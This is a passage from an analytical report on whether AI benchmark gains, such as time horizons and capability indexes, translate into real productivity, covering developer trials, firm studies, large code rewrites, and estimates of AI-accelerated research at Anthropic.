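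The critics are right that "models are improving exponentially" has no definite meaning without a scale. The horizon has grown exponentially in minutes, while ECI has grown roughly in a straight line in points, and a smooth change of scale can turn either trend into the other. Whether progress is gradually accelerating also depends on the scale, because stretching one part of it can make any smooth upward curve straight.

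Some comparisons, however, depend only on the order of the models and their release dates. OpenAI reached an ECI of about 142 with o1 in December 2024, and Anthropic reached about the same level two months later. Anthropic reached about 150 three and a half months after OpenAI. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order would give the same delays, though uncertainty in the scores could change them.

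A sudden break in the trend would also appear on most other scales. If the rate of progress doubled overnight, the slope would double that night whether progress was measured in points, in minutes or on any other scale, unless the scale itself had a kink at that exact level. If the acceleration of April 2024 was sudden, it is therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale than a gentle upward curve would be. But with so few leading models, the data can't easily distinguish a sharp break from a gradual change over a year.

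The scale itself could also have a kink at that level. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were trained to improve. ECI assumes that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. If that assumption fails where the newer benchmarks take over from the older ones, steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration. METR's original tasks combine very short tasks with longer ones, which could create a similar kink, so the two measures may agree about 2024 because they share a flaw.

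The fall in OpenAI's loss doesn't have this problem, because the company used the same sample of code throughout. The acceleration is a real change in how fast its models got better at predicting that code. But it doesn't show how much more capable the models became, and Kaplan's examples show that this can differ greatly from one model to the next.

For ECI, Epoch AI could test the objection by running the same set of benchmarks on models from before and after the break. It would need benchmarks that GPT-4 could partly solve and on which o3 still scored well below the maximum. If the break appeared on several such benchmarks from different fields, new benchmarks could not be the cause.

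## Whether benchmark gains appear in real work

Time horizons and capability indexes come from tests, so neither measures how much more work people get done with a better model. To find that out, researchers have timed programmers, counted the software that companies finish and watched novices in a laboratory. These studies take months, and AI developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear.

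### Developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known of these studies between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The best models of early 2025 already had time horizons of around 50 minutes, so there was no reason to expect a slowdown from their scores.

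METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code. It included ten people from the first trial and 47 new participants, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Developers | AI tools | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
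| Second trial, 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from slower to faster, although both of the later intervals include the possibility of no change. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the later results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

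Leaving out a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks and one 20-hour task, 38 hours of work in all. AI shortens each small task by 5% and cuts the 20-hour task to two hours, so the total falls to about 19 hours. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, METR measures only the 5% saving.

The second trial had other problems. Developers often did something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people. METR thinks the true speedup was larger than the raw figures show, but can't tell by how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates what the missing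 tasks and people might have added. Even with assumptions chosen to favour AI, the estimated speedup is only about 20%.

One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and compare two models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight working hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. The Fable 5 users matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that four months of model progress can help people at work, but it comes from one task with an easily measured goal. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

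### From more code to finished software

Faster programming helps a company only if the code gets through review and into the product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of code, projects and meetings at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison assumes the firms would otherwise have developed similarly.

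After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of issues and projects they finished rose so little that chance could explain it, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues had not become noticeably bigger, so engineers do not seem to have been doing more work per issue. Most of the extra code seems to have been held up in review, where reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for revision.

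The estimates are averages across all engineers at a firm, including those who never used the agents, so a keen user may gain more than 30%. The data also end three months before Fable 5's release.

### Two large rewrites

Some projects have produced much larger gains. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was written mostly in the language Zig until its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. In his announcement for Bun (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic had bought the project in December 2025 and that much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

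Translating 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust took 11 days in May 2026, according to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report. One agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and another fixed them, and up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at API prices and estimated that three developers would have needed about a year.

The job suited agents unusually well because the old program defined the correct behaviour and its tests could check the new one. All the tests passed on six platforms before Sumner merged the code, and the team had not deleted or skipped any. The new version also worked in practice. *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* (Willison, 2026) reports traces of it in an ordinary installation of Claude Code, which runs on millions of devices.

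Humans and agents still had much to do after those 11 days. The team ran 11 rounds of security checks and fixed 19 known regressions (things the move had broken). Sumner had promised a stable release for 7 July, but Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found no stable release by 27 July. The project's bot was also producing changes much faster than the project could deal with them. Lockwood found that the bot's open pull requests had nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, records more missed dates up to 17 August and over 5,000 open pull requests in total.

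Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to merging a million lines of code that no human had reviewed. As 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026) reports, Kelley asked why the tests had missed the old version's bugs if they were thorough enough to guarantee the new code. Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler catches memory errors that tests can miss. It doesn't catch ordinary logic errors, so Kelley's objection still applies to those.

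GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project took about three and a half months, and that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

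Both estimates of the time saved come from engineers at companies that sell AI coding tools. The savings would be large even if the estimates were far off. But companies tend to choose projects like these because agents can do them, so the same savings don't apply to an average week of programming.

### Faster research at Anthropic

AI companies have early access to the strongest models and use them heavily, so if AI speeds up research anywhere, it should do so there. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024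 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

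METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted evidence that includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR took no payment from Anthropic, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

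The assessment is also partly circular as evidence about real work, because it uses benchmark scores to measure the output of Anthropic's research. It suggests that AI helps researchers produce higher-scoring models sooner. METR leaves open whether those models are also improving twice as fast at messier work.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from a similar figure that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

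In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Campbell (2026) reports the company's figure for the first measure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If Claude did that 26% without using any staff time, and people did the rest at their old speed, the staff would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain is probably larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

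Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each had contributed half of the old rate of progress and only methods sped up, methods would have to advance three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Developing new methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times the labour, because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace.

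Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's tenfold figure. But people judge their own speed badly, and METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speedup very unlikely for an earlier model. Cotra's calculation also relies on the doubling and on METR's view that AI caused most of it, so an error in either would affect the result. The doubling has much better support than the tenfold figure.

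Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its internal estimates. In August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

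### Novices in a laboratory

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, but most biologists also have to work with their hands. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

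A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit. If about half of the novices complete a task, two groups of 76 or 77 would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. The models in the trial were also more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer models might give better advice, but we can't tell from their benchmark scores, because tests such as GeneBench-Pro have the model analyse data and don't involve a beginner carrying out a procedure.

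Novices may also be unrepresentative of scientists in general, because an experienced biologist can recognise bad advice and already knows how to handle the equipment. For example, skilled laboratories made and tested the proteins that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed.

### The wider economy

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the effect of the stock market boom is included. These gains come from investment and higher share prices, so they don't show that AI has made workers more productive. Furman calls the signs of AI productivity gains "debatable and not large".

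Even a big improvement in one occupation can be hard to see in national figures. If workers who produce 2% of GDP became 30% more productive, GDP would rise by 0.6%, which ordinary swings in growth could hide. Furman's view is therefore compatible with large gains in programming, but not with gains of that size across most office work.

Call centres are a more direct test, because chatbots can do part of the job. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. The timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, but companies may also have cut staff because demand was weak or because they moved customers to websites and apps. In the Philippines, the industry association says its contact-centre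 and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

Even if chatbots caused the whole decline, that would not show that they do the work as well as people, since a company can save money by offering worse service. Steady employment would not show that AI tools are useless, either. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in jobs at firms that adopted coding agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but a firm whose engineers write more code may still keep them all.

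### Why the effects are smaller than the scores suggest

Part of the gap comes from comparing new scores with old studies. The 19% slowdown METR measured dates from early 2025 and involved an earlier generation of models than Fable 5. The returning developers' improvement and METR's pilot both suggest that newer models help more. But the age of the studies can't be the whole explanation, because the models of early 2025 already did well on tests while slowing developers down, and the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had agents until March 2026 without finishing significantly more work.

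Missing context is a good explanation for the result of the first METR trial. The developers knew their projects well, while the AI started without that knowledge. Unfamiliarity can slow work a great deal, as METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers showed. The explanation also fits the success of rewrites, since the old code contains most of what an agent needs to know. It fits the second trial less well. The new recruits included people with smaller and less mature projects, which should involve less unwritten knowledge, yet they seemed to gain less than the returning developers. The confidence intervals are wide, so that difference may be due to chance.

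The best direct evidence is for the extra work of checking code. Chen and Stratton observed longer reviews and more revisions at hundreds of firms, and Bun accumulated thousands of unmerged changes. METR's merge study found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, so someone has to read every passing patch. Suppose a feature takes ten hours, four for writing code and six for planning, reviewing and testing. Halving the coding time saves two hours, but if the reviewer then needs an extra hour, the whole feature takes only 10% less time.

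It is harder to say how much unmeasured judgment matters. Models did poorly on METR's tests of evaluation design and philosophical argument, and METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Yet Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled. Weak judgment therefore limits an agent working alone more than one working for a researcher who supplies the judgment. No field study has measured how much of the researcher's time supplying it takes.

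Slow adoption probably explains most of the difference between AI companies and the rest of the economy. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, while those at the firms Chen and Stratton studied add 30% more. A typical firm has to get security and legal approval and then run a pilot before most of its staff can use a new tool. But Anthropic has stronger internal models, and its staff build them for a living, so other companies may not see the same gains even once everyone has access.

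### When benchmarks understated the models

Scores can also understate how useful models are. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Bun rewrite, done the same month, would have taken three developers a year, or about 6,000 hours. Sumner's agents could do it because the translation could be divided into many short tasks, each of which they could check. Anyone who had taken the time horizon as a limit on the size of project that AI could handle would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds.

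Test conditions can also lead to scores that understate a model's ability, as the standard harness did with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. No exam score could have shown in advance that models would solve open mathematical problems.

Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, so both estimates may be too low.
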